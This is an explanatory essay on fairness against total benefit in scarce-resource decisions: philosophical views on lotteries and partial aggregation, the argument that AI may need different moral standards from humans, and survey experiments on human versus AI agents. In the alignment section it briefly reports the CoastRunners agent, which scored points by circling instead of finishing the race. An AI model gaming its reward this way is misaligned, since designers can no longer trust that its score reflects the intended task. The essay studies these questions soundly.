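# Fairness Against Total Benefit in AI Decisions: Should AI Follow the Same Moral Standard as Humans?

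## What is the conflict, and why does it make alignment hard?

Fairness and total benefit are two standards for deciding whom to help when there is not enough help for everyone. Total benefit is the sum of the good done to everyone affected, measured, for example, in lives saved or years of life. Fairness concerns how the decision treats each person who needs help, regardless of the total. The two standards often lead to the same decision. When they do not, the decision-maker has to give up some of one for the other, and philosophers and AI researchers have begun to ask whether an AI system should make that trade-off the same way as a human.

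Suppose a hospital has one course of a treatment and two patients, A and B, who will both die without it. With the treatment A would live for another 10 years and B for another 12. Giving it to B yields 12 life-years. Tossing a coin yields

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 12 = 11$$

life-years in expectation, and it gives each patient an equal chance of survival. Fairness here costs one expected life-year.

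If one patient would gain *a* years and the other a larger number *b*, a coin toss loses (*b* − *a*)/2 expected years compared with treating the patient who would gain more. The loss is zero when both would gain the same, and 15 years if B would gain 40 and A only 10. The hospital could also weight the lottery by the years each patient would gain. If B would gain 12 years and A 10, B would then get the treatment with probability 12/22, or about 55%, and the expected loss would fall slightly, from 1 year to about 0.9. Either lottery gives both patients what philosophers call a fair chance, but these calculations don't settle whether the hospital should accept the loss.

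Real allocation systems face the same kind of choice. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of donor livers in the United States. Sharing livers over a wider area evens out regional differences by giving the sickest patients access wherever they live, but the longer journeys cost more and put the organs at risk. Somebody therefore has to decide how many deaths to accept for greater geographic equity. Bertsimas and colleagues, whose work Wang discusses, simulated hundreds of policies on historical registry data. For each policy, they recorded total deaths, variation in access between regions, transport distance, and how ill the recipients were. They then discarded any policy that another policy beat on one measure and matched on the rest. Among the remaining policies, improving one measure always meant worsening another, and the researchers left the choice among them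 to policymakers.

In *Moral Dilemmas*, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane reserve the word "dilemma" for situations in which every option has a strong moral reason against it and it is appropriate to feel torn. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee and sees a child collapse in the street doesn't face a dilemma in this sense. The promise counts for something, but stopping to help is obviously right, and there is no good reason to feel torn. One of their examples of a dilemma, taken from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, is a hospital director who has one liver for two dying boys. The case of A and B is also a dilemma, since either choice leaves somebody to die. B's two extra years are a reason to favour B, and the dispute is over whether that reason is strong enough to decide the matter.

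Choices like these are allocation dilemmas, in which somebody must decide who gets a scarce good. Much of the psychological research on moral dilemmas deals with sacrificial dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, where the question is whether to harm one person to save several. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane warn against treating sacrificial dilemmas as typical of the rest. Someone who would never divert a runaway train towards a bystander might still give the treatment to B without hesitation.

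### Three things called fairness

The coin toss reflects one idea of fairness, that people should have equal chances. This idea rests on claims. A claim is a person's moral reason to receive help, and its strength depends on what that person stands to lose. The philosopher John Broome held that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on randomness in algorithmic decisions, applies his view to AI systems. A's claim is nearly as strong as B's, but if the hospital gives the treatment to B, A gets nothing, just like someone with no claim. The case for a lottery is that it can divide the chance of treatment between them when the treatment itself cannot be divided.

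Another idea is priority to the worse off, which holds that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that where egalitarian norms of justice apply to AI systems, fair outcomes require particular attention to the worst-off members of society. In the hospital case, priority need not favour a lottery. Suppose A is 30 years old and B is 60. Without treatment, A would die having lived half as long as B, so priority is a reason to treat A outright. If the ages are reversed, priority and total benefit both favour treating B, and only the idea of equal chances supports tossing a coin.

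In machine learning, "fairness" often means instead that a system should not treat some groups of people worse than others. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) classes racist or sexist behaviour by models as a failure of alignment, to the extent that people do not want it. This kind of fairness has little to do with the conflict in the hospital, because A and B could be of the same sex, race and class and the hospital would still have to choose between the coin and the extra year. Group fairness would matter if, for example, the estimate of 10 years for A reflected the poorer care that people like A usually get. Otherwise, the conflict with total benefit comes from equal chances and priority.

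### Alignment and its two parts

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, divides it into a technical part and a normative part. The technical part is how to get values into a system so that it reliably acts on them, and the normative part is which values to put in. One of his examples of technical failure is an agent that learned to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners by going round in circles, without ever finishing the race its designers wanted it to win.

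In the hospital case, a technical solution would be a system that always does what its designers decided, whether that is treating B or tossing the coin. The normative question is what they should decide, and the usual general formulas don't help much with it. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) object to two of them, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be "helpful, honest and harmless", partly because neither gives a system adequate guidance across the many areas in which people use it. In the hospital, helping B means leaving A to die, and an honest system could recommend either treating B or tossing the coin. The formulas don't provide a way to manage trade-offs between the claims of different people, which Gabriel (2020) says alignment needs.

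Gabriel also doubts that the two parts are independent. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can over time. This has the same structure as utilitarianism, the moral theory that tells people to produce the greatest total happiness. He therefore expects such agents to be easier to align with theories that maximise something than with theories built on rights. If designers reward a system with one point per life-year, the policy with the highest score treats B every time, and a designer who wants a lottery has to add it deliberately. This fact about the training method gives no reason to think that B should get the treatment.

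### The hard-problem argument

Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff called their 2025 paper on this subject *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment*. The difficulty they have in mind belongs entirely to the normative part. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. To align an AI system, designers need a target: a standard that picks out the right action from those available.
2. The usual target is what a human should do in the same situation.
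3. The right way to resolve a conflict such as fairness against total benefit, or the way people expect an agent to resolve it, may depend on whether the agent is a human or an AI.
4. So even complete knowledge of how humans should act would not fix the target for an AI.

Even if moral philosophy were finished and everyone knew that a human doctor should treat B, a designer would still have to argue that the same standard applies to AI before concluding that an AI system should also treat B. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, point out that logic does not require the same standard for both, and that it does not follow automatically from morality either.

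The first premise is hard to dispute, and the second is roughly right but oversimplified. Chen and Xie report that much alignment research uses how humans would act as its benchmark, which is slightly different from how they should act. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) describes one version of the idea, building "artificial moral agents" under the same moral standards as people, but rejects it as infeasible. But a lot of the field does not aim at human conduct at all. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most of them never define values and rely on "preferences" instead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises that habit and argues that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social role, which could differ from the standards for humans.

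The argument probably also works against someone who aims at preferences, because a preference can be about what a doctor does or about what a machine does. The hospital could train its system on records of doctors' past decisions, using a method that infers people's goals from their behaviour. The system would then learn a standard for doctors. Or the hospital could show people pairs of decisions by the system and ask which they prefer, in which case it would learn a standard for machines, at least if the people answering had a machine in mind. The two methods should produce much the same system if everyone applies one standard to both doctors and machines. Otherwise, they could produce one system that treats B and another that tosses a coin, and the engineers who built each one could truthfully say that they had aligned it with human values.

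### Value forks

The argument depends most on the third premise, which describes the possibility of a value fork. *Value Forks*, a seminar abstract by Kneer (2025), defines this as a case where people want artificial agents to realise different moral values from human agents in otherwise identical situations. Here, the doctor and the AI system have the same two patients and the same single course of treatment, and the only difference is who, or what, decides.

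By definition, a fork can go in either direction. In Kneer's illustration, people prefer a human to follow moral rules and an AI to maximise overall utility. By contrast, Chen and Xie report that in Kneer's experiments with Viehoff on scarce resources, people more often wanted fairness over welfare from AI agents than from human ones.

Kneer separates two questions. The first is whether ordinary people want different values from humans and machines, which experiments can answer. The second is whether it is appropriate to hold humans and machines to different values, which requires moral argument. The answers can differ. People might want machines to toss coins only because they distrust machines, in which case they would judge humans and machines differently even though the same standard is right for both. Or there might be a good reason, which hardly anyone has noticed yet, to hold machines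 to a different standard. Gabriel makes the general point that studying what people do or believe is not enough to work out what ought to be done, since people can be mistaken.

The kind of fork the hard-problem argument needs depends on the aim of alignment. If the aim is an AI that behaves as people want, a fork in their judgments is enough to make the third premise true. If the aim is an AI that does the right thing, survey results will not establish the premise, however large the sample. Chen and Xie ask what people think the designers of a system should do, which may be a third standard.

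The third premise also has a weaker reading. Perhaps the same principle applies to humans and machines but gives different results because they differ in some morally relevant way. Chen and Xie accept that this could explain the divergence in their own experiment. If so, the argument supports a weaker conclusion. A designer who knew only the verdicts for human doctors would still not know what to build, but one who understood the principle behind those verdicts could apply it to the facts about the machine. On this reading, the problem seems difficult only in an ordinary way. It would be hard in the special way that Kneer and Viehoff's title suggests only if being human or being an AI mattered in itself, or if the study of human ethics did not reveal the relevant differences.

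### What the problem is not

Moral disagreement is a separate obstacle. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, examine three leading methods of alignment: crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of a model's answers) and constitutional AI (training on a written set of principles). They argue that where reasonable people disagree, none of the three gives a controversial answer enough justification or political legitimacy. That problem concerns whose view should prevail, whereas a value fork can arise even when everyone agrees. Suppose every resident of a town thinks that a doctor should treat B and that an AI system should toss the coin. A developer who asked them only about doctors would build a system that treats B, which none of them wants. Disagreement can also occur without a fork, as it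 would if half the residents favoured the coin and half favoured B, but each gave the same answer for doctors and AI systems.

Better training would not solve the first developer's problem, because a system that followed its instructions perfectly would always treat B, which is not what the town wants.

Philosophers also use "hard choices" in another, technical sense. Wang uses the term for choices between incommensurable options, where neither is better than the other but they are not equally good either. Suppose a hospital director cannot rank treating B outright against tossing the coin, and then learns that skipping the lottery would let B start treatment sooner and live a month longer. If the two options had been exactly equal, the extra month would decide the matter. If the director still has no preference, they were incommensurable. Wang argues that current AI agents cannot recognise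 such cases because their designers build them to find the best option by some measure, and that this would remain a problem even after people had settled their moral disagreements. But a hard choice in this sense concerns how two options compare for a single agent, so the residents of the first town may not face one, since they may find both of their answers obvious.

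## When does a fair chance count for more than a better outcome?

The simplest answer is that it never does. On a utilitarian view, a fair chance matters only for its results, so the hospital should treat B, who would gain 12 years to A's 10. Health services reason similarly when they rank treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how healthy the person is.

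The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for this view in the 1950s. Imagine someone who has to choose the hospital's policy without knowing which patient they are, and who is equally likely to be A or B. If the hospital always treats B, this person can expect

$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 12 = 6$$

life-years. If it tosses a coin, they can expect

$$0.5 \times (0.5 \times 10) + 0.5 \times (0.5 \times 12) = 5.5$$

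Harsanyi held that a rational person who was equally likely to be each of the people affected would choose the policy with the most expected well-being. The choice would be impartial because the person could not favour anyone. The policy with the best expected outcome for that person also has the highest total well-being, so impartial choosers would be utilitarians.

Someone who wants a longer life and doesn't know which patient they are has no reason to choose the coin here, however much they dislike risk. Exactly one patient survives under either policy, so their chance of survival is 50% whatever the hospital does. A survivor lives 12 years if the hospital always treats B, but either 12 or 10 if it tosses a coin.

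This also points to a weakness in the argument. Harsanyi's thought experiment gives everyone an equal chance before the hospital acts, so tossing a coin would add nothing. But the real patient A has no chance of treatment under a policy of treating B.

Peter Diamond, another economist, objected along these lines in 1967. Suppose A and B would each gain 10 years. The total is then the same whoever gets the treatment, so on Harsanyi's view giving it to B is as good as tossing a coin. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives both people a fair chance. He accepted that individuals choosing for themselves might care only about final outcomes, but thought a society could also care about how it reaches them.

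If Diamond is right about the equal case, a fair chance must also be worth some loss. It would be strange if flipping a coin were better when B stood to gain 10 years but worse when B stood to gain 10 years and a minute. But this doesn't show that a fair chance is worth a whole year.

A utilitarian could reply that a lottery has already taken place, because B's better prognosis is as much a matter of luck as a coin toss. But the same argument would allow the hospital to treat whichever patient was taller.

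John Rawls used a similar thought experiment, the "veil of ignorance", in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but reached a different conclusion. The people behind his veil choose principles for their society's basic institutions, and Rawls denied that they have any grounds for assuming they are equally likely to be anyone in it. He argued that they would protect themselves against the worst positions, and so would accept economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst off.

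What this implies for A and B depends on what "worst off" means. If it refers to how people end up, flipping the coin and treating B are tied, because one patient dies either way. If it refers to people's prospects, flipping the coin is better, because it gives A 5 expected years instead of zero. Rawls did not intend the principle for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients.

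### Worse for whom?

Harsanyi and Diamond both accepted that a total exists and disagreed about whether anything else matters. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, rejected the total itself. In his main example, the owner of a drug can save either David, who needs the whole supply to survive, or five others, who need only a fifth each. Taurek questions the common view that the owner should save the five because five deaths are worse than one, and asks who they are worse for. They are worse for each of the five, but David's death is worse for David, and nobody suffers a loss five times as great as his.

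Taurek thinks it makes sense to add up the value of objects. If six equally valuable objects were in a fire, he would save five in one room over one in another, because together the five are worth more to him. But he cares about a person's loss because of what it means to that person. So if he could save either five people or one, he would toss a coin to give all six a 50% chance. He would do the same if the choice were between fifty people and one.

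Tossing a coin to decide whether to save five people or one gives everyone an equal chance, but the extra deaths are a lot to accept. An average of three people die with a coin toss, compared with one if the five are saved. With fifty people against one, the coin toss leads to an average of 25.5 deaths.

Taurek also argues from what people may do for themselves. If the drug belonged to David, he could keep it without wronging anybody. Taurek infers that a third party who owned the drug, and had no special obligations to anyone, could also give it to David. Likewise, if A owned the treatment, A would not have to give it up and die so that B could have 12 years. On Taurek's view, then, nobody is obliged to treat B just because B would gain more. A public hospital may differ, because it probably does have special obligations to its patients.

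Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, restated this argument using one stranger's life and another stranger's arm, which brings out its most doubtful premise. The argument requires that a bystander ought to do whatever the owner of the arm ought to do. But people may refuse to give up their own arms because the loss would be theirs, and the bystander would suffer no such loss. Taurek accepts the consequence that it wouldn't be wrong for a bystander to save the arm and let the other person die. Most people probably think it would be wrong, and would take this as a reason to reject the argument.

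### Fairness as one reason among several

Someone can reject Taurek's view of numbers and still toss a coin to decide between A and B. In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Lawlor argues that people have wrongly assumed we must choose between counting numbers and giving equal chances. On Broome's proportional view of fairness, both could count.

Fairness in Broome's sense is purely comparative, so if A and B have equal claims to a treatment, the hospital could satisfy them equally by giving it to neither. Nobody thinks it should, so fairness can't be the only thing that matters. The good of saving a life outweighs the unfairness of saving only one person. The lottery is a compromise because it still saves someone and gives the loser a chance of the treatment, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for the treatment itself.

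The hospital therefore has to weigh the unfairness of giving A no chance against the good lost by tossing a coin. In the case of A and B, the claims are almost equal and the expected loss is one year, so the case for a lottery is quite strong. In Taurek's case, tossing a coin would save two fewer lives on average, and Broome can say that this loss is too great. But his theory doesn't specify how many life-years fairness is worth.

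It is also unclear how B's two extra years should count. Broome distinguishes claims, which are owed to a person, from other reasons to help that person. If the two years strengthen B's claim, fairness favours giving B better odds, as in the weighted lottery. But they may only be a good result of treating B that doesn't strengthen B's claim, as useful research B was about to finish would be. In that case the claims are equal, and fairness calls for an even coin toss.

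### Benefits too small to count

T. M. Scanlon's moral theory also compares people one at a time. For Scanlon, an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only on their own behalf, so a thousand people cannot combine their small complaints into a large one.

Such a theory favours treating B, although one might expect it to favour tossing a coin. If the hospital treats B, A can complain of losing a half chance of 10 years, or 5 expected years. If it tosses a coin, B can complain that a certain 12 years has become a half chance, a loss of 6 expected years, which makes B's complaint slightly stronger. To justify the coin, the hospital would have to treat the two complaints as equal on the grounds that each patient's life is at stake.

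Scanlon does not always favour a lottery, even when complaints are equal. He thinks Taurek should save the five rather than the one, because the claims would balance with one person on each side, and each additional person should make a difference. This raises the question of whether something less than a life could also break a tie.

In Frances Kamm's best-known case on this point, a doctor has enough medicine to save only one of two people from a lethal illness. Saving the first would leave enough medicine to cure a third person's sore throat, which would otherwise last a week. A utilitarian doctor would therefore save the first patient and cure the sore throat. Kamm thinks this would be wrong, because a week's sore throat is too trivial to justify denying the other patient an equal chance of living. She calls the cure an irrelevant utility. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, summarises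 her principle as the view that some gains and losses are too small to include in a decision when much more is at stake for others.

Kamm's principle would favour tossing a coin for A and B if the two years were an irrelevant utility, but they probably aren't. Two years of life are worth far more than relief from a sore throat, and they go to B, who already has a grave claim, rather than to a bystander with a trivial one. The principle would be much more plausible if B stood to gain 10 years and a week. It is an answer to utilitarians who would give up a fair chance for any gain at all, but it doesn't specify how large a gain must be to count.

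### Adding up only the relevant claims

Scanlon and Kamm both think that small harms sometimes don't count against much larger ones. In Scanlon's version, numbers matter only when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Such views, known as partial aggregation, reflect the common judgment that saving enough people from paralysis can take priority over saving one life, but curing any number of headaches cannot.

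Ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis has no such limit. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023), in *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, give the example of a mild ailment that reduces health by a thousandth of a QALY every year from age 20 to 80. A thousand cases add up to 60 QALYs, which is what a healthy 20-year-old loses by dying 60 years early. A Norwegian committee proposed giving extra weight to people with large health burdens, but that would only raise the number of mild cases that equal one such death from one thousand to three thousand. Dutch policy comes closer to partial aggregation because it gives burdens below 0.1 QALY a year no claim on public money that could instead save lives.

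Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) sets out the most influential version of partial aggregation, Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The decision-maker sets aside the irrelevant claims, adds up the rest by strength, and chooses the option with the greatest sum.

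Voorhoeve's rule counts against tossing a coin between A and B, although people often group it with the case for fair chances. Both will die without treatment, and B would gain more, so B has a slightly stronger claim, at least if the patients are otherwise alike. A's claim is relevant to B's, but there are no other claims to add to A's side, so the rule implies that the hospital should treat B. The rule limits which benefits the hospital can add together, and by itself it puts no value on chances. Someone who favors the coin toss needs a separate principle, such as Kamm's or Broome's.

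Voorhoeve's reason for drawing the line between relevant and irrelevant claims is that people may give their own interests some extra weight, but only up to a point. Someone may refuse to lose a leg to save a stranger's life, but may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. In *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (2017), he builds on this, proposing that we count a claim only if we could sympathise with the person's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim.

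### When another option changes the ranking

The best-known objection to partial aggregation concerns choices among three or more options. In *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, Mann (2022) describes a decision-maker who can save one person from death, 100 people from serious injury, or a million people from headaches. Suppose that injuries are relevant to death and headaches to injuries, but headaches are not relevant to death. Suppose also that 100 injuries outweigh one death and 1,000 headaches outweigh one injury.

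The decision-maker should then prevent the injuries rather than the death. They should also prevent the headaches rather than the injuries, because a million headaches are worth 1,000 injuries, and the death rather than the headaches, because the headaches don't count next to a death. Whichever option they choose, they should have chosen another, so it is hard to see how any of them could be right.

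Voorhoeve proposes judging each harm's relevance against all the available options. When one option is to prevent a death, the headaches no longer count, and preventing the injuries is best. This breaks the circle, but it has the drawback that an option nobody chooses can change which of the others is right. The decision-maker should prevent the headaches if the only alternative is preventing the injuries, but should prevent the injuries once saving a life is also an option.

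Tomlin thinks partial aggregation can survive this objection. He argues that even utilitarians can get circles of this kind, so we should not expect "ought to be chosen over" to behave like "is taller than". Suppose someone has to give a prize to one of three candidates, and everyone else would be happiest if Ann won, then Bea, then Cat. Cat, however, would be miserable if she lost to Ann. Choosing between two candidates at a time, a utilitarian might have to pick Ann over Bea, Bea over Cat, and Cat over Ann. What choosing Ann involves depends on who loses, and defenders of partial aggregation can say much the same about relieving a headache when somebody else's life is at stake.

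Mann rejects Voorhoeve's solution because it gives implausible answers in other cases. She argues that relevance holds only between pairs of options. A headache can be a reason to choose the headache option over the injury option without being a reason to choose it overall. This view brings back the circle, so she also argues that a choice among three options depends on more than which option beats which, and that a decision-maker can use further considerations to pick one.

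Tomlin nevertheless criticises partial aggregation, and his own objection seems more damaging. Suppose that a rescuer can save either one person from death or ten from severe impairment, and that saving the ten is right by a narrow margin. Now add one person with a mild impairment to the first group and a billion such people to the second. Mild impairments are relevant to severe ones but not to death. If the rescuer compares each claim with those in the other group, the single mild impairment counts but the billion do not, so the addition could change the decision in favour of the first group. Shifting rankings may be tolerable, but here people with identical claims are treated differently because of who is in the other group. This is awkward for partial aggregation, since much of its appeal comes from taking each person's claim seriously.

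Some philosophers have responded by cancelling equal claims against each other and then considering what is left. Kneer and Viehoff point out in *Partial Aggregation* (2025) that this conflicts with Kamm's judgment about the sore throat, because once the two lives cancel out, the sore throat is the only claim left and decides who lives.

### What people think a human should do

Defenders of these views rely heavily on their intuitions, and experiments can show how widely others share them. Kneer and Viehoff adapted Kamm's case for 109 participants. Sally is in the jungle with one dose of antidote, and two women have been bitten by a king cobra. If she saves one particular woman, she can also give that woman's husband an aspirin for a mild headache that would otherwise last 30 minutes. In the group that read this version, 55.2% said that Sally should toss a coin. Another group read that the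 husband was about to develop "tolerabilis", an invented disease that causes a mild headache about once a week for life. Only 21.6% of that group chose the coin, and 66.7% thought that Sally should save the woman whose husband she could also cure.

*Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs*, an abstract for a 2026 philosophy and psychology conference, reports a larger version with 309 participants. When the extra benefit was curing a mild headache, participants chose the coin 65.4% of the time. With tolerabilis instead, they chose the coin 36.6% of the time and the better outcome 58.8% of the time. It made no significant difference whether participants imagined themselves or somebody else making the decision.

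Support for the coin fell by about 30 points in both experiments, though the percentages differed. A weekly mild headache is still trivial compared with death. So although many people treat some benefits as irrelevant, for most of them the benefit doesn't have to grow much before it counts.

The same abstract describes two experiments in other settings. In one, 323 participants read about a shift leader who has one ambulance for two accidents. Each accident has a driver who will become paraplegic without prompt treatment, and one accident also involves another injury. When that injury was another person's bruised ankle, about half of the participants chose to toss a coin to decide where to send the ambulance. When it was another person's lost finger, about 60% sent the ambulance to that accident and about a third still chose the coin. When the driver would also lose a finger, nearly everyone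 sent the ambulance to that driver.

The last of these is closest to the hospital case, because B's extra two years also go to somebody who already has a serious claim. It suggests many people would treat B outright. But the participants in this experiment didn't compare lengths of life, and people may feel differently when a patient loses a chance of survival because of a shorter life expectancy.

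The other experiment asked 207 people where to shoot down a terrorist's drone when either choice would kill five civilians in one of two buildings. If one building had a beautiful garden, 54% preferred to toss a coin. If it was a landmark, only 18% did. In both versions, more than 91% said that the two groups of civilians had equally strong claims. Many were therefore willing to give up a fair chance for the sake of a building even though they considered the claims equal, which is hard to explain if equal claims always require a lottery.

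It is also somewhat unclear what people mean when they choose a coin toss. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked participants which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of young dependents. One group of 62 people could choose to toss a coin, and did so in 275 of 930 decisions, or about 30%. Another group of 60 had to pick a patient.

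Many people who chose the coin probably leaned towards one patient. If they had all seen the two patients as equal, their votes should have split evenly without the coin option. Instead, assuming that the two groups were otherwise similar, the results imply that about 70% of those votes would have gone to the more popular patient. These people may have wanted to give the other patient a fair chance, or they may have wanted to avoid deciding, which is not a view about fairness. McElfresh and colleagues cite research in which people facing moral choices did not want to "play god" and preferred to leave the decision to someone or something else.

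### How many people aggregate?

Support for partial aggregation depends a good deal on how researchers ask about it. Kneer and Viehoff had 77 American participants compare treating ten patients with acute appendicitis, which is fatal without treatment, with treating larger numbers of patients with less serious conditions. Of the participants, 94% said that no number of harmless cysts on the hand could outweigh the ten lives, and 68% said the same of a non-cancerous growth that causes constant headaches. Across all the comparisons, 58% of participants allowed numbers to outweigh severity in some cases but not others, 39% never allowed it, and 3% always did.

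Luptakova and Voorhoeve found much more variety in a sample of 389 people chosen to be more representative of the British public. They asked how many cures for a nail disease, or for paraplegia, would be as important as saving 100 people from a fatal illness. By their narrower count, 33% gave answers that fit partial aggregation, 12% gave answers that fit unlimited aggregation, and 12% always put the lives first.

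The remaining 44% fitted none of these views, most often because they gave equal priority to 100 people facing death and 100 facing paraplegia, even though they had rated death as worse. Luptakova and Voorhoeve suggest that some might hold a view like Taurek's, on which a bystander may take the side of either group. Others may just have disliked choosing. The survey did not offer a lottery, so anyone who wanted one may also have settled for equal priority.

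Kneer and Viehoff's participants had to name a number or say that no number was enough. They could not give the two groups equal priority, which probably explains part of the difference between 58% and 33%. Both studies are evidence against the idea that unlimited aggregation is common sense, but neither shows that people commonly accept partial aggregation.

### From what people think to what is right

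These results can affect the argument over whether the hospital should toss a coin, though they can't establish that it should. Many moral philosophers use a method called reflective equilibrium, in which they adjust general principles and judgments about cases until the two fit together. If only philosophers shared Kamm's judgment about the sore throat, we would have reason to suspect that their theories had shaped it. The experiments make that suspicion less plausible, though mainly for Britain and the United States.

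Surveys can also test whether a proposed explanation matches the way people think. Kneer and Viehoff tested Voorhoeve's idea that relevance depends on what people may keep for themselves. They asked 138 people whether saving enough fingers could outweigh saving a life, and then how much they would be obliged to sacrifice to rescue someone from a burning building. Of the 138, 65.9% said that no number of fingers could outweigh the life. If these people reasoned as Voorhoeve does, they should have thought themselves obliged to give up a finger for the rescue, but about 41% of them said that they were obliged to make only a smaller sacrifice. Kneer and Viehoff acknowledge that this does not refute Voorhoeve, because his argument concerns the correct view of what people may keep, which ordinary people may not hold.

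A popular judgment carries less weight if there is a good explanation of why people would make it even if it were false. Broome and Parfit have both warned that people's intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable. This is a serious problem for the judgment that no number of headaches could outweigh a death, because nobody can really imagine a billion headaches, but not for the coin toss, which involves only two or three people. People may, however, choose the coin to avoid responsibility, and the current experiments do not rule this out. Support for the coin falls as the extra benefit grows, which could be because larger benefits outweigh people's concern for fairness or because higher stakes overcome their reluctance to choose. Asking participants to explain their choices, or letting them hand the decision to another person instead of a coin, would help to distinguish these explanations.

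Public opinion matters more directly when a public body makes the decision. Luptakova and Voorhoeve argue that a health authority's legitimacy depends partly on whether the public regards its principles as reasonable, because it acts in the public's name and spends the public's money. This could give a health authority a reason to use a lottery, one that an individual doctor convinced that B should get the treatment would not have. But this reason also has limits, because Luptakova and Voorhoeve would give weight to the public's preferences only where they are reasonable, and it takes moral argument to decide which preferences are reasonable.

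## Do people want AI to choose differently from a human?

People sometimes seem to want AI to choose differently from a human. The most direct evidence comes from Kneer and Viehoff, who found that when resources are scarce, people more often want fairness over welfare from an AI than from a human. If that also holds in the hospital, some people who would let a doctor treat B would want an AI in the doctor's place to give A a fair chance.

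Chen and Xie report the direction of this result but not its size, and the size matters. Suppose that 50% of people want a doctor to toss the coin and 65% want an AI system to toss it. The 15-point gap is the share of people who would switch to the coin when the AI system replaces the doctor, minus the share who would switch away from it. At least 15% of people must then hold the two to different standards, but as many as 85% might hold them to the same one. A designer who follows the majority would still care about the gap, because people are evenly split on the doctor but a majority want the AI system to toss the coin.

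The direction is a little surprising, since people often think of computers as cold maximisers. But what people predict a machine will do can differ from what they want it to do. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) lists a perceived tendency towards utilitarian reasoning among the things that make people uneasy about AI in moral matters. Someone who predicts that the hospital's system will always treat B may want it to toss a coin for that reason. Researchers often write that people "expect" AI to be more utilitarian than humans, which could mean either that people predict this or that they want it.

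### Trolleys and mine trains

Psychologists have studied sacrificial dilemmas for longer, and their early results went the other way. In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues published an experiment about a runaway mine train carrying four miners, who will die unless somebody switches it onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. According to a summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), participants thought the switch more permissible for a robot than for a human, and far fewer thought a robot did wrong by making it. They also blamed a human considerably more for switching than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot almost as much for doing nothing as for switching. Even if people want machines to be fairer than humans with scarce medicine, these participants seemed to want robots to be more willing than humans to sacrifice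 one person to save four.

Later studies weakened this impression. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2021 study by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz of participants in the United States and Japan found that judgments of wrongness did not depend on whether the agent was a human or a robot. In 2025, Malle and colleagues reported thirteen studies. According to Chen and Xie, these show that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in trolley-style dilemmas but blame humans less than robots for doing nothing. These thirteen studies, led by the researcher who reported the original difference, should count for much more than the 2015 experiment alone.

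How the victim dies may also matter. In the mine-train case, the death is a side effect, since switching the train would save the four just as well if the side rail were empty. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop a trolley is to push someone into its path, so the victim is a means of saving the others. Chen and Xie report that people tend to apply similar norms to humans and robots when the death is a side effect, but different norms when the victim is a means. They cite a 2023 study by Chu and Liu in which more people thought a robot should sacrifice the victim than thought a human should.

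People may therefore hold AI and humans to different standards only in a fairly narrow class of sacrificial dilemmas, where they want AI to give more weight to total benefit. These results don't contradict Kneer and Viehoff, because someone can hold one view about killing and another about distributing medicine. But the results make it hard to say simply that people want AI to be either more or less utilitarian than humans.

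### Should, permissible, wrong, blame

These studies disagree partly because researchers asked different questions. Calling an act permissible or required states a norm, while calling it wrong applies a norm to something an agent did intentionally. Zhang and colleagues explain that when people assign blame, they also consider how far the agent caused the harm, whether it meant to, what its reasons were, and whether it could have prevented the outcome.

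People can therefore agree about the norm and still blame two agents differently. Suppose everyone thinks the hospital should toss a coin, but a doctor and an AI system each treat B without tossing one. People might forgive the doctor, because they can imagine how hard it would be to leave a life to a coin toss, but not the AI. Chen and Xie describe something like this in the research on sacrificial dilemmas, where people's empathy softens their blame of humans but not of robots. A value fork concerns which values people want an agent to act on, so answers about what the agent should do are direct evidence about it, and answers about blame add hardly any.

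Zhang and colleagues' own experiments show that the result depends on what participants are asked to rate. In Experiment 1, 195 undergraduates read about a trolley that would kill five people unless someone switched it onto a track where it would kill one. The decision-maker was either a railway worker or an AI program, and it either switched the trolley or let it run on. Participants rated the action on four 100-point scales. They rated the AI's action as less moral than the worker's (53 against 62) and blamed the AI more (44 against 32). Their ratings of permissibility and wrongness did not differ significantly between the AI and the worker.

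Experiment 3 used the same trolley case with 236 other students, who also read a footbridge case. This time the gap between the AI and the worker in the trolley case appeared on permissibility (50 against 59), and the agent had no significant overall effect on morality or blame. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reading two dilemmas may have changed what participants paid attention to. That is possible, but the effect is weak evidence because it appeared on different scales in different experiments.

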